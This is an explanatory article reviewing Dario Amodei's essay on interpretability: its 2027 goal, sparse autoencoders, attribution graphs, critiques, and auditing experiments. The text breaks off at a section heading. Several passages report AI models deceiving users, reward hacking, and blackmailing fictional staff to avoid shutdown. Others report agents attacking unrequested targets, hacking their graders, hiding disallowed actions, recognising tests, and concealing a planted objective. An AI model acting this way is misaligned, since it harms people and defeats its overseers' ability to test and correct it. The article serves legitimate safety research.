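# Dario Amodei's "The Urgency of Interpretability": its review of the field and its 2027 goal

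## What the essay argues and what goal it sets

*The Urgency of Interpretability* is an essay by Dario Amodei about interpretability, which is research into the inner workings of AI models. He published it on his personal website on 24 April 2025. Amodei is the chief executive and a co-founder of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He was previously a senior research scientist at Google Brain and then vice president of research at OpenAI, where he helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3, according to the host of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*. The essay reviews about a decade of interpretability work, argues that the work has become urgent, and sets Anthropic the goal of reaching the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

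Amodei has a stake in the research he praises, and he is fairly open about it. Most of the recent results in his review come from Anthropic, and he acknowledges that his years at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic influence his account of the field's history. He tells competitors that Anthropic will try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, especially in industries that value explanations for decisions, and that if they don't like this they should invest more themselves. Anthropic also invests in interpretability start-ups, and the essay advertises jobs on its interpretability team. Readers can take the technical claims seriously and still want independent evidence for them.

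### Why a trained model is opaque

An ordinary program follows instructions that a person wrote. If a food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver, somebody wrote the code for tipping. To make a large language model, the kind of system behind Claude and ChatGPT, engineers choose a general architecture, a body of data and a training procedure. The procedure then gradually adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its outputs score well. Nobody picks the individual numbers or knows beforehand what arrangement training will produce. Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder and one of the first people to study the insides of networks systematically, likes to say that these systems are "grown more than they are built". Amodei compares the engineers to a gardener, whose choice of species, water, light and trellis determines roughly where a plant will grow but not its exact shape.

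Claude is opaque even to Anthropic, which has all of the model's numbers and can print them out. The numbers have no labels to explain what they mean. When Claude processes an input, each of its layers produces another list of numbers, called an activation, which changes with the input. These lists contain whatever the model has computed about a question on the way to its answer, but not in a form that a person can read directly.

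Interpretability research tries to explain what a model computes by examining its internals as well as its outputs. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch Amodei focuses on most, aims to reverse-engineer a network into understandable parts and the connections between them. A black-box method tests a model using only its inputs and outputs, including any reasoning it produces before its answer.

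### The argument

Amodei begins with the problems caused by the opacity of AI models. His main worry is that training could produce a model that deceives people or seeks power without anyone intending it. Developers test for this by talking to their models, but a deceptive model would also deceive its testers by behaving well. Amodei compares the method to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which may yield some useful information but shouldn't be relied on.

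Opacity also makes misuse harder to prevent. Developers put filters on models to stop them helping with, say, biological weapons, but there are a huge number of possible jailbreaks (prompts that get round the safeguards), and the only way to discover one is to try it. Amodei suggests that developers who could see inside a model might block jailbreaks systematically and establish what dangerous knowledge the model has. Because nobody can set firm limits on a model's errors, businesses keep models out of many financial and safety-critical jobs. Opacity is also a legal barrier in mortgage assessment, where lenders must explain their decisions. Amodei briefly adds that opacity limits what biologists can learn from models that predict protein and DNA data, and that it leaves people unable to judge whether an AI system might be sentient.

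Some of these concerns depend on interpretability more than others. A bank could learn a good deal about a model's error rate from enough ordinary testing. Amodei's argument is strongest for deception, where more ordinary testing helps least because the model's behaviour in tests may itself be deceptive.

Amodei then argues that understanding models has become possible. He points to methods that pick out recognisable concepts inside a model and trace how one leads to another, and to an exercise in which teams at Anthropic, some using interpretability tools, searched for a fault that colleagues had planted in a model. Such results made him feel that the field was "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way". In the long run, he hopes for a "brain scan", a check-up with a high probability of finding a wide range of faults, including tendencies to lie or seek power and vulnerability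 to jailbreaks.

Amodei wants interpretability to serve as a hidden test of a model's goals, like the test set that machine-learning researchers keep apart from the training data to check whether a model has learned more than its training examples. Training may teach a model to look well-intentioned when it isn't, and a check that wasn't used in training could still expose this. He therefore advises developers to be very hesitant about training production models on the results of interpretability tools, and to avoid consulting those results too often during a single training run. Both practices would leak information about the test into the training, though the second would do so more slowly.

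Amodei's argument does not require interpretability to be the only safeguard, and he says in a footnote that he does not mean to imply that it is. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* partly to refute that stronger claim, then added a correction saying that Amodei had not explicitly made it.

Finally, Amodei argues that AI is improving faster than our ability to understand it. He considers it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be wholly ignorant of the workings of systems so central to the economy and national security. He describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence, but says partial progress counts because each advance lets researchers diagnose somewhat more problems.

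### Whether anyone had seen real deception

Amodei wrote in the essay that nobody had yet seen "solid evidence in truly real-world scenarios of deception and power-seeking", because researchers who can't see inside a model cannot catch it thinking deceitful thoughts. Within days, a user of LessWrong, a forum popular with people who work on AI safety, objected that such evidence was already public. The user cited "Sydney", the erratic persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, for power-seeking, and two then-new models, Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, for deception. Both models had a reputation for lying to users and for reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

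Amodei narrows the claim a good deal in his third footnote. He grants that in many experiments, a lot of them Anthropic's, models lied or deceived when researchers had guided their training in a somewhat artificial way. He also grants that models in real use had done things that looked vaguely like cheating on a test, which he considers more degenerate than dangerous. But he had seen no evidence of dangerous behaviour arising naturally, or of a general intent to deceive to gain power over the world.

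The two sides disagreed less about what models had done than about whether to call it deception. A model that cheats on a task and misreports the result has deceived somebody in the ordinary sense of the word, so the objector was right in that sense. The claim in the footnote was much harder to refute, but someone who read only the main text would not have known that Amodei meant that claim.

Amodei wrote differently in January 2026, when he cited "ample evidence" in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI systems are unpredictable and hard to control, and listed deception, blackmail and scheming among their behaviours. His detailed examples were still laboratory experiments, though one took place in Anthropic's real production training environments. In that experiment, Claude cheated against instructions and went on to other destructive behaviour. In another, Claude sometimes blackmailed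 fictional employees who were about to shut it down.

The incidents of 2026 have made the sentence in the main text outdated, though not quite the footnote. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes a swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, in what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, and tried to hack the software that was grading them. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic's interpretability team reports that Claude and other systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and have tried to cover up disallowed actions. This conduct does not by itself show whether any model has a general intent to gain power.

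Amodei also guessed in the last footnote of the 2025 essay that interpretability would be the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence of danger. But the incident that helped persuade him to call for a slower pace in September 2026 consisted of the agents' behavior, much of which was visible without looking inside the models.

### Three proposals

Amodei first asks companies, universities and non-profit groups to put more people on interpretability research. He says Google DeepMind and OpenAI should allocate more resources to it, and he recommends the field to neuroscientists, who can collect data from an artificial network far more easily than from a brain. He presents the 2027 goal here as Anthropic's own contribution.

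Second, he wants governments to make AI companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He opposes legally requiring the tests themselves because he considers the practice too undeveloped for anyone to know what the law should require.

The third proposal is to restrict exports of advanced chips to China. Amodei already favoured this for geopolitical reasons, and it would also hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. His new argument is that a lead of one or two years would let democratic countries use part of that time to work on interpretability before they build the most powerful systems. In a footnote, however, he doubted that any slowdown to address risk was possible against market pressure, even among companies in democratic countries. He thought that truly compelling evidence of danger might make one just barely possible.

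Legislators have since acted on the second proposal. Two transparency laws that Anthropic supported, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, had passed by January 2026. In November, Amodei (2026) outlined much broader legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would also cover testing and auditing, place outside evaluators inside companies, and limit how fast AI improves itself.

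### Two dates for interpretability, and one for AI

The 2027 goal applies to one company, Anthropic. Amodei also makes a prediction about the field as a whole. He would "bet strongly" that, on its current course, interpretability will become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI, a true "MRI for AI", within 5 to 10 years of the essay's publication, which means between spring 2030 and spring 2035.

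Press coverage often conflated the two. *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027* (Gülen, 2025), published the day after the essay, gave the longer range in its body but only 2027 in its headline. The headline of ITdaily's *Brain Scan for AI* gave 2027 as the date for the brain scan itself. The mistake is easy to make because Amodei describes the two achievements in similar words and never explains how they relate. He probably meant the 2027 goal as an earlier, rougher version of the MRI that would detect most problems in the models of its day but might not explain them or work on far more capable systems.

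The difference matters because Amodei thought that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. By this he means AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most fields, works alone on tasks for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies. If such AI arrived at the end of 2027 and the MRI at the earliest point in Amodei's range, the gap between them would still be more than two years, which is longer than the lead he hoped to get from export controls. With the earliest AI and the latest MRI, the gap is about nine years. These gaps would shrink if the AI arrived later, since 2026 and 2027 are the early end of his expectations. But if the early dates were right, the 2027 goal was the only part of the interpretability plan due at about the time the world would need it.

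### What would count as meeting the goal

Amodei defines none of the terms in the goal. Whether a method works "reliably" depends on at least two rates: the share of real problems it finds and the share of sound models it wrongly flags. Suppose that 10 models in 1,000 have a hidden fault, and that a method finds 9 of them but also flags 5% of the other 990. That makes about 50 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in six is genuine. A developer might call the method reliable because it detects 90% of faults, yet still need to do a lot of further checking before acting on its results.

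"Most" presumably means more than half of a model's problems. When researchers plant the problems, they know the total and can calculate the share a method finds. Nobody has a complete list of the problems that arise naturally in a commercial model, so the share found there can only be estimated, and each newly discovered fault may change the estimate. Counting also treats all faults alike, so a method that found nine harmless quirks and missed one plan to deceive the model's developers would score 90%.

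The word "problems" in the goal could mean everything on Amodei's list for the brain scan, or only deception and hidden goals. The phrase "interpretability can" also doesn't specify whether the tools must find a problem alone. When investigators use them alongside black-box methods, the black-box methods may be responsible for any success. If interpretability is to be an independent check, the useful measure is how many problems it finds that the other tests miss.

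The deadline, "by 2027", is also ambiguous. It could mean before 2027 begins, which is less than four weeks away as of early December 2026, or before it ends, which is nearly thirteen months away.

Anthropic has set more exact goals than this one. A goal from February 2026, listed in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, called for an in-house method of finding jailbreaks in the filters that guard against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to match or exceed the combined abilities of everyone in the company's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for the jailbreaks they find. Anthropic set a target date of 1 January 2027, expressed "moderate confidence", and planned to test the result with a report comparing the two sets of findings. It marked the goal complete on 6 October 2026.

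A precise version of the interpretability goal might require that, by 31 December 2027, investigators who see only a new model's internals can find more than half of the problems deliberately planted in it, without having seen the list. The planted problems would be of several kinds. The investigators might also have to raise false alarms on no more than one sound model in twenty, and find some naturally arising problems that black-box tests had missed. These thresholds are arbitrary, and Anthropic has not adopted them. Amodei's words also fit a much looser goal, that interpretability tools have helped to find a number of real faults, which would be far easier to meet.

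## How the tools in the essay's review work, and how its claims have held up

Amodei's history begins with networks that classify images. A neuron in such a network is a single number in a layer's activation. The network calculates it as a weighted sum of the previous layer's numbers, usually replacing a negative result with zero. Between 2014 and 2020, researchers found neurons that responded to things people could name. Amodei's example is a car detector, which became active partly because wheel detectors were active lower in the image. Researchers could follow this small circuit because each concept had its own neuron.

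Language models were much harder to interpret. From 2021, Anthropic's researchers found some readable neurons in them, but Amodei describes the vast majority as "an incoherent pastiche of many different words and concepts". Researchers call neurons that respond to a mixture of things polysemantic. Amodei writes that Anthropic called this phenomenon superposition, but superposition is a hypothesis about why neurons are polysemantic. In 2026 some researchers disputed both the hypothesis and the observation it is meant to explain.

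### Superposition

According to the superposition hypothesis, a network overlaps concepts so that it can store more of them than it has neurons. Each concept corresponds to a direction, a particular pattern across many neurons, which researchers call a feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed when this arrangement benefits a network. Amodei co-authored the paper.

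Suppose a layer has only two neurons but needs to store three features, A, B and C. An activation is then a point on a plane, and the features can point 120 degrees apart: A along (1, 0), B along (−0.5, 0.87) and C along (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the activation by that feature's direction, number by number, and adds up the results.

If only A is active, the activation is (1, 0). A correctly reads 1, but B and C each read −0.5 even though neither is active. Elhage and colleagues call these false readings interference. A cut-off at zero removes them because they are negative.

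A and B interfere with each other when both are active. Their directions add up to (0.5, 0.87), so each feature reads 0.5 instead of 1. A would give the same reading if it were half active alone, so the next layer can't use that reading to distinguish the two cases. If all three features are active, they cancel out and the layer appears to contain nothing.

| Active features | A after the cut-off | B after the cut-off | C after the cut-off |
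|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

So the scheme works only if few features are active at once. If each feature is independently active 1% of the time, B or C will disturb A about 2% of the time that A is active. If each is active half the time, that rises to 75%.

Elhage and colleagues saw how small networks adapt to this trade-off by training them to store five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Layers in real models have far more neurons, and the number of directions that barely interfere with each other grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

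Amodei says this work gave Anthropic "a strong theoretical basis" for pursuing the hypothesis. It was a fair reason to do so, but the experiments used tiny networks and artificial data, and Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear" what would generalise to real networks.

### Sparse autoencoders

If a model uses superposition, researchers can see its activations but don't know the directions that make them up. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network meant to find those directions. It has a large dictionary of possible features and learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few of them.

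Let $x$ be an activation. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, calculates how strongly each dictionary entry $i$ is present:

$$f_i(x)=\text{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x+b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ and $b_i$ are numbers that the SAE learns, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each entry's direction $d_i$ by its strength and adds up the results, along with a constant $c$, to rebuild the activation:

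$$\hat{x}=c+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following quantity as small as possible, on average, over a great many activations:

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

The term on the left is the reconstruction error, and the term on the right is a penalty that pushes most strengths to zero. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. The penalty includes the length of each direction, $\|d_i\|$, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

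The formula has no term for meaning. Researchers hope that the most economical description of an activation will use the same concepts as the model, but they have to check this afterwards.

### The claim of 30 million features

Amodei writes that Anthropic found "over 30 million features" in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. The figure comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), for which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three SAEs on activations from halfway through the model. The largest had 33,554,432 dictionary entries, but about 65% of them were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words), leaving roughly 12 million that were.

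Some of the silent entries might respond to very rare concepts that the sample didn't contain, but Templeton and colleagues call the silent entries "dead" and expect better training to reduce their number. The 30 million is therefore the size of the dictionary, and about 12 million is a better figure for the features Anthropic had found. Even that is too high if some live entries don't stand for real concepts.

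The corrected number strengthens Amodei's next point. He believes that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so Anthropic had found perhaps 1% of them rather than 3%. The reconstructions, which used fewer than 300 features per token on average, also left up to 35% of the variation in the activations unexplained.

### Automatic labels and Golden Gate Claude

Nobody can label millions of features by hand, so Anthropic used another model, Claude 3 Opus. It read examples of text that activated a feature, wrote an explanation of the feature, and then used that explanation to predict the feature's activity on text it hadn't seen. Accurate predictions suggest that the explanation is good. Templeton and colleagues used this method to compare 100 random features with 100 random neurons and found the features significantly easier to explain on average.

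Labels were most reliable when a feature was strongly active. The Golden Gate Bridge feature responded most strongly to references to the bridge, but also weakly to other landmarks. Templeton and colleagues had more difficulty measuring the opposite error, where a concept is present but its feature is inactive. An auditor would care a great deal about that error, because an inactive deception feature might mean only that the SAE had missed the deception.

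Researchers can also test a label by changing the feature's strength and seeing how the model responds. When Templeton and colleagues held the bridge feature at ten times its highest normal value, Claude began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's "Golden Gate Claude," a version of the model with this feature turned up, mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations.

A less famous experiment is more useful for judging the method. One feature was active on mistakes in code, including division by zero and misspelled variable names in three programming languages, but not on a spelling mistake in English. Turning it up made Claude produce an error message for error-free code, and turning it far down made Claude predict the output that faulty code would have given without the fault. The researchers had labelled the feature by looking at what activated it, so its effect on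 Claude's behaviour was separate evidence for the label.

Templeton and colleagues also found features related to deception and power-seeking, and warned against overinterpreting them. A model needs some concept of lying to summarise a detective novel, so finding that concept in a model doesn't show that it lies.

### Google DeepMind's negative result

In March 2025, a month before the essay, Smith, Rajamanoharan, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a disappointing test of SAEs, which Amodei doesn't mention. They tested whether SAEs could beat simpler methods at a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts to Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. The method had to recognise a harmful request even when a jailbreak disguised it, and pass harmless prompts that only looked harmful, such as a request to put a dangerous-sounding sentence into capital letters.

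The simpler method was a linear probe, a classifier that learns a single direction in the activations from labelled examples. The team trained it on 4,046 prompts and tested it on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks that weren't in the training data. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier gets 1. The probe got 1.0 on the training data, 1.0 on similar held-out data, and 0.999 on the prompts from other datasets.

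Classifiers built from SAE features did worse. A single feature couldn't fit even the training data. A classifier with about 20 features could fit it and do well on similar prompts, but was distinctly worse on the new ones. The team had expected a few meaningful features to carry over better than a probe that could use every accidental pattern in the data. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

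Smith and colleagues concluded that SAEs were unlikely to be a "game-changer" any time soon and that the field had probably invested too much in them. They made basic SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs as a tool. Their decision also drew on failures elsewhere. For example, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple baselines could match SAEs on several tasks where SAEs had looked promising.

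The SAEs did help the DeepMind team find an accidental clue in its data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts detected question marks, which worked because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental clues, which probably helped the linear probe as well.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment didn't test the main claims for SAEs. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce classifiers that generalize better than an ordinary probe. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the size of the gap still suggested the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts.

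Marks's objection to the comparison between classifiers is a good one, but another of the team's results is harder to answer. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions did worse on the new prompts than one trained on the original activations, because the SAE had lost information about harmful intent that was in the model.

The experiment is less informative about problems that nobody has thought of, because a linear probe needs labelled examples, so somebody must already know what to look for. SAEs don't need labels, and the DeepMind team agreed that they could still help researchers come up with hypotheses, so they still have a real use in Amodei's plan. But the essay, published in April 2025, doesn't mention that a leading team had just lost much of its confidence in SAEs, the tool behind a large part of the progress the essay describes.

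### Attribution graphs

A list of features doesn't explain how a model gets from a question to an answer. The most recent advance the essay reviews is the attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build one.

Language models alternate between attention, which moves information between positions in the text, and blocks of neurons, which process the information at each position. Ameisen and colleagues train a relative of the SAE, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the blocks of neurons using features that are mostly inactive. Putting the transcoder in place of those blocks gives a "replacement model" whose parts are easier to interpret.

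Researchers then run a single prompt, holding the attention patterns fixed at those the original model used and adding "error nodes" to correct for the transcoder's errors. The influence of one feature on another is then the strength of the first multiplied by a fixed weight. The full graph can have millions of connections, so a program removes those that matter least to the output. With the usual settings, this cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the behaviour explained by about 20%. Researchers then group related features by hand and test the resulting explanation on the original model.

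Amodei's example is a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, completed a sentence with the same content. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to favour the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, Claude answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it was using the intermediate step. The researchers' graph also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, which Amodei leaves out, so Claude was using a shortcut as well as reasoning in two steps.

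*ADAG* (2026) reports that researchers have since found a very similar circuit in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and uses the state-capitals questions to test a fully automatic way of describing attribution graphs. In the essay, Amodei said that people still found circuits by hand and that Anthropic was working on automating the process.

In his other main example, which concerns rhyme, Claude was given a line ending in "grab it" and wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before Claude began the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features there, Claude wrote a different line ending in "habit". Amodei says circuits show how a model plans its rhymes, but the researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. Either Claude doesn't always plan ahead or the transcoder sometimes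 fails to capture the plan.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from those successes, and even there the graphs capture only a small part of what the model is doing. Amodei doesn't mention the one-quarter estimate, which is rough and subjective but would have given his readers a much better idea of how often the method worked.

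Some of the failures occur because the method treats attention as fixed, so it can't explain why the model moved information from one place to another. For example, Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude three options for the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed that Claude answered "B" because B was the correct option, but it didn't show how Claude worked out which option was correct.

Error nodes are a worse problem for safety. In one test, a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling and Claude refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. Jailbreaks often use unusual inputs like this, and a transcoder trained on ordinary text is likely to do badly on them.

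The replacement model also doesn't always behave like the original. In a small research model, the replacement using the largest transcoder produced the same next token as the original about 50% of the time on a test that left out the easiest tokens. The error nodes make the two models' outputs match on the prompt under study, but the replacement may still reach the answer through a different mechanism. When Ameisen and colleagues changed a feature, the graphs predicted the effects a few layers later reasonably well, but those many layers later much less well.

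Lindsey and colleagues saw "a very significant likelihood" that the method would miss the computation that mattered, and concluded that a safety test that finds no problem should reassure a developer only a little. This was Anthropic's own view four weeks before Amodei wrote that the field was on the verge of a breakthrough. His optimism was based more on how the tools were improving than on what they could already guarantee.

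In May 2026 Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words. Its paper *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says the outputs of the older tools "don't speak for themselves". According to Lindsey, by December the interpretability team had moved its main focus away from decomposing whole networks.

### The 2026 challenge to superposition

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its early evidence. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had studied vision models with Chris Olah. In 2019 they found a car feature that seemed to spread into a group of unrelated dog neurons. This finding became the standard example of superposition in a vision model. Cammarata now says that no later part of the network used that combination of neurons to recover the car, so the car wasn't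 represented there.

Cammarata makes a similar case for language models. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he calls each sign a pole. In preliminary audits of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an automated project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. He attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

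He thinks many neurons that look mixed have grown outwards from one idea. His example is a neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well call it incoherent.

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the researcher includes. It suggests that most neurons are far more readable than people believed, but it is best not treated as a measurement.

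Anthropic published related evidence in November. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's computation as well as what makes them active. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B was active for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the Gospel of John, but in both cases it made the word "John" more likely.

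This may explain part of the conflict with the older results. Templeton and colleagues judged neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet by the texts that activated them, and a neuron like the "John" one could score poorly on that test even though its function is clear.

Even when neurons are readable, there can be many of them. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to Cammarata's essay, argues that neurons are sparse enough to study directly. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), the LessWrong user inneratom-ai extended the sparsity test to 23 open models by measuring how many neurons each model needs on a token to keep its predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

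Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons, though easy to read, were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but generally better than keyword search. DeepMind's SAEs had also done worse than trained classifiers.

Amodei says that hopelessly mixed neurons blocked progress until SAEs separated the concepts. If Cammarata is right, this part of Amodei's history needs revising, because much of the mixture came from weak tools and flaws in early models, and researchers could have gone on studying neurons directly. Shone and Dunlap's finding would require a smaller revision, since neurons may well respond to the jumble of inputs that Amodei describes, but that need not stop researchers from working out what the neurons do.

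Neither finding would invalidate the experiments with the Golden Gate Bridge or with Texas and California, which changed the behaviour of real models. Ameisen and colleagues had already pointed out that attribution graphs can use neurons in place of transcoder features. Superposition could also remain in the residual stream, which Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on. The residual stream is a running list of numbers to which every layer adds its results. If a model has more single-purpose neurons than the list has numbers, their contributions have to overlap there.

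## Using the tools to find problems in models

Amodei's main evidence that interpretability can find faults is an exercise that Anthropic published a month before the essay, in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). A red team of researchers gave a model a hidden objective, and four blue teams tried to discover it. The red team knew the answer, so it could grade the results, which isn't possible in an audit of a commercial model.

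### A planted objective

Developers train chatbots partly with a reward model, a second model that scores answers by imitating human judgement. The red team made up 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. It used invented documents to teach Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models make these errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. Claude then exploited the other five too. The 52 behaviours have nothing in common except that reward models supposedly score them highly, so this was good evidence that Claude had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models. The red team also trained Claude never to reveal this objective.

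The blue teams first investigated the model freely. The red team then showed them one of the odd behaviours and asked them to find its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams could search a sample of the training data, and all three found the answer. The fourth team had no training data and failed. The teams' access to the model itself also varied, so the missing data may not fully explain the failure.

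The best-performing team needed only one researcher and 90 minutes. It gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and used an SAE to see which features activated. One feature led it to the documents about reward-model errors. The result astonished Anthropic's researchers until they found that the same sentence worked just as well as a query in a semantic search, which ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to the query.

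The SAE worked better when the researchers started from an odd behaviour, such as Claude putting chocolate in an omelette recipe. Searching for the recipe returned only more recipes. But features for reward-model errors were active while Claude wrote it, and by turning these features on and off, the researchers showed that they helped cause Claude to add the chocolate. Anthropic still concluded that the work didn't establish whether interpretability adds value to audits in practice.

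Amodei writes that multiple blue teams succeeded and that some of them used interpretability productively. Both statements are true, but he doesn't mention that every successful team had the training data, or that an ordinary search could replace the SAE in the fastest success. A later Anthropic experiment gives more reason for caution. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report that automated auditors succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the faulty model, but failed with one whose training data lacked the invented documents. A real fault may not come with a small set of documents that reveals it.

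### Why developers shouldn't train on the results

In footnote 8 of the essay, Amodei advises keeping interpretability as a hidden test. This makes sense because a detector responds only to a sign of a fault, so training a model to give a clean reading can remove the sign without fixing the fault.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden fault, and that a detector catches 80 of them with no false alarms. If developers discard those 80, 920 models remain, of which 20, or about 2%, are faulty. Suppose developers instead retrain the 80 until the detector no longer flags them, but in half of these cases the retraining removes only the sign the detector looks for and leaves the fault. All 1,000 models now pass the detector's test, though 60 are still faulty.

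Using the detector too often does the same damage more slowly. If developers keep changing a model's training and rechecking the model until the result looks good, they favour changes that satisfy the detector.

A test is useful only if developers can act on its results. Findings are safest to act on when they lead to a cause that developers can confirm in some other way, such as a batch of bad training data. Developers can then remove the data without relying on the detector's score to decide whether the repair worked.

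### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before releasing a model, developers test how it behaves in invented situations where it could do harm, as in Anthropic's blackmail test. Recent models often recognise these tests, and a model that behaves well in a test it recognises may behave differently elsewhere.

In 2025 Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic dealt with this problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by subtracting a direction associated with evaluation awareness from the model's activations while it was running. The rate of misbehavior in the team's tests rose from 0% to 8%.

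Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explain how Anthropic found such directions in a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers gave it one prompt saying that it was being tested and a matching prompt that didn't say this, then took the difference between the two sets of activations. Subtracting more of this difference made the model mention testing less often in the three evaluations where it had noticeably done so.

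The Sonnet 4.5 result is some of the best evidence for Amodei's argument, because it concerns a real model and a problem that ordinary tests had missed. It doesn't show that Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave 8% of the time in real use, because the tests were built to tempt the model and subtracting the direction may have weakened other things, such as its caution. The researchers still had to watch the model's behaviour to see the problem. Interpretability gave them a better behavioural test, which is useful but falls short of a brain scan.

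### How natural language autoencoders work

The researchers could subtract evaluation awareness only because they already suspected it. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) don't require such a guess. An NLA consists of two models, both made from copies of the model under study, and works as follows:

1. The original model processes some text, and researchers copy an activation $x$ from one of its middle or later layers.
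2. The describing model receives $x$ in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of fewer than 500 tokens.
3. The rebuilding model reads only the description and produces its own version of the activation, $\hat{x}$.
4. Training adjusts both models to reduce the reconstruction loss, which is the average of $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$. The describing model gets a higher reward when its words lead to a closer match.

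The original model doesn't change during this process, so training an NLA doesn't teach it to hide anything. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

$$1-\frac{\text{average of }\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\text{average of }\|x-\bar{x}\|^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. An NLA that always produced this average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reached 0.6 to 0.8. A score of 0.7 means the reconstructions miss 30% of the variation in the activations. It doesn't mean that 70% of the sentences in the descriptions are true.

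The loss doesn't reward truth or even readable English, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. In some early runs, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the score rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues largely prevented this by first training both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. To check for a code, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. These changes made the rebuilt activations only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

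### Faults in real models

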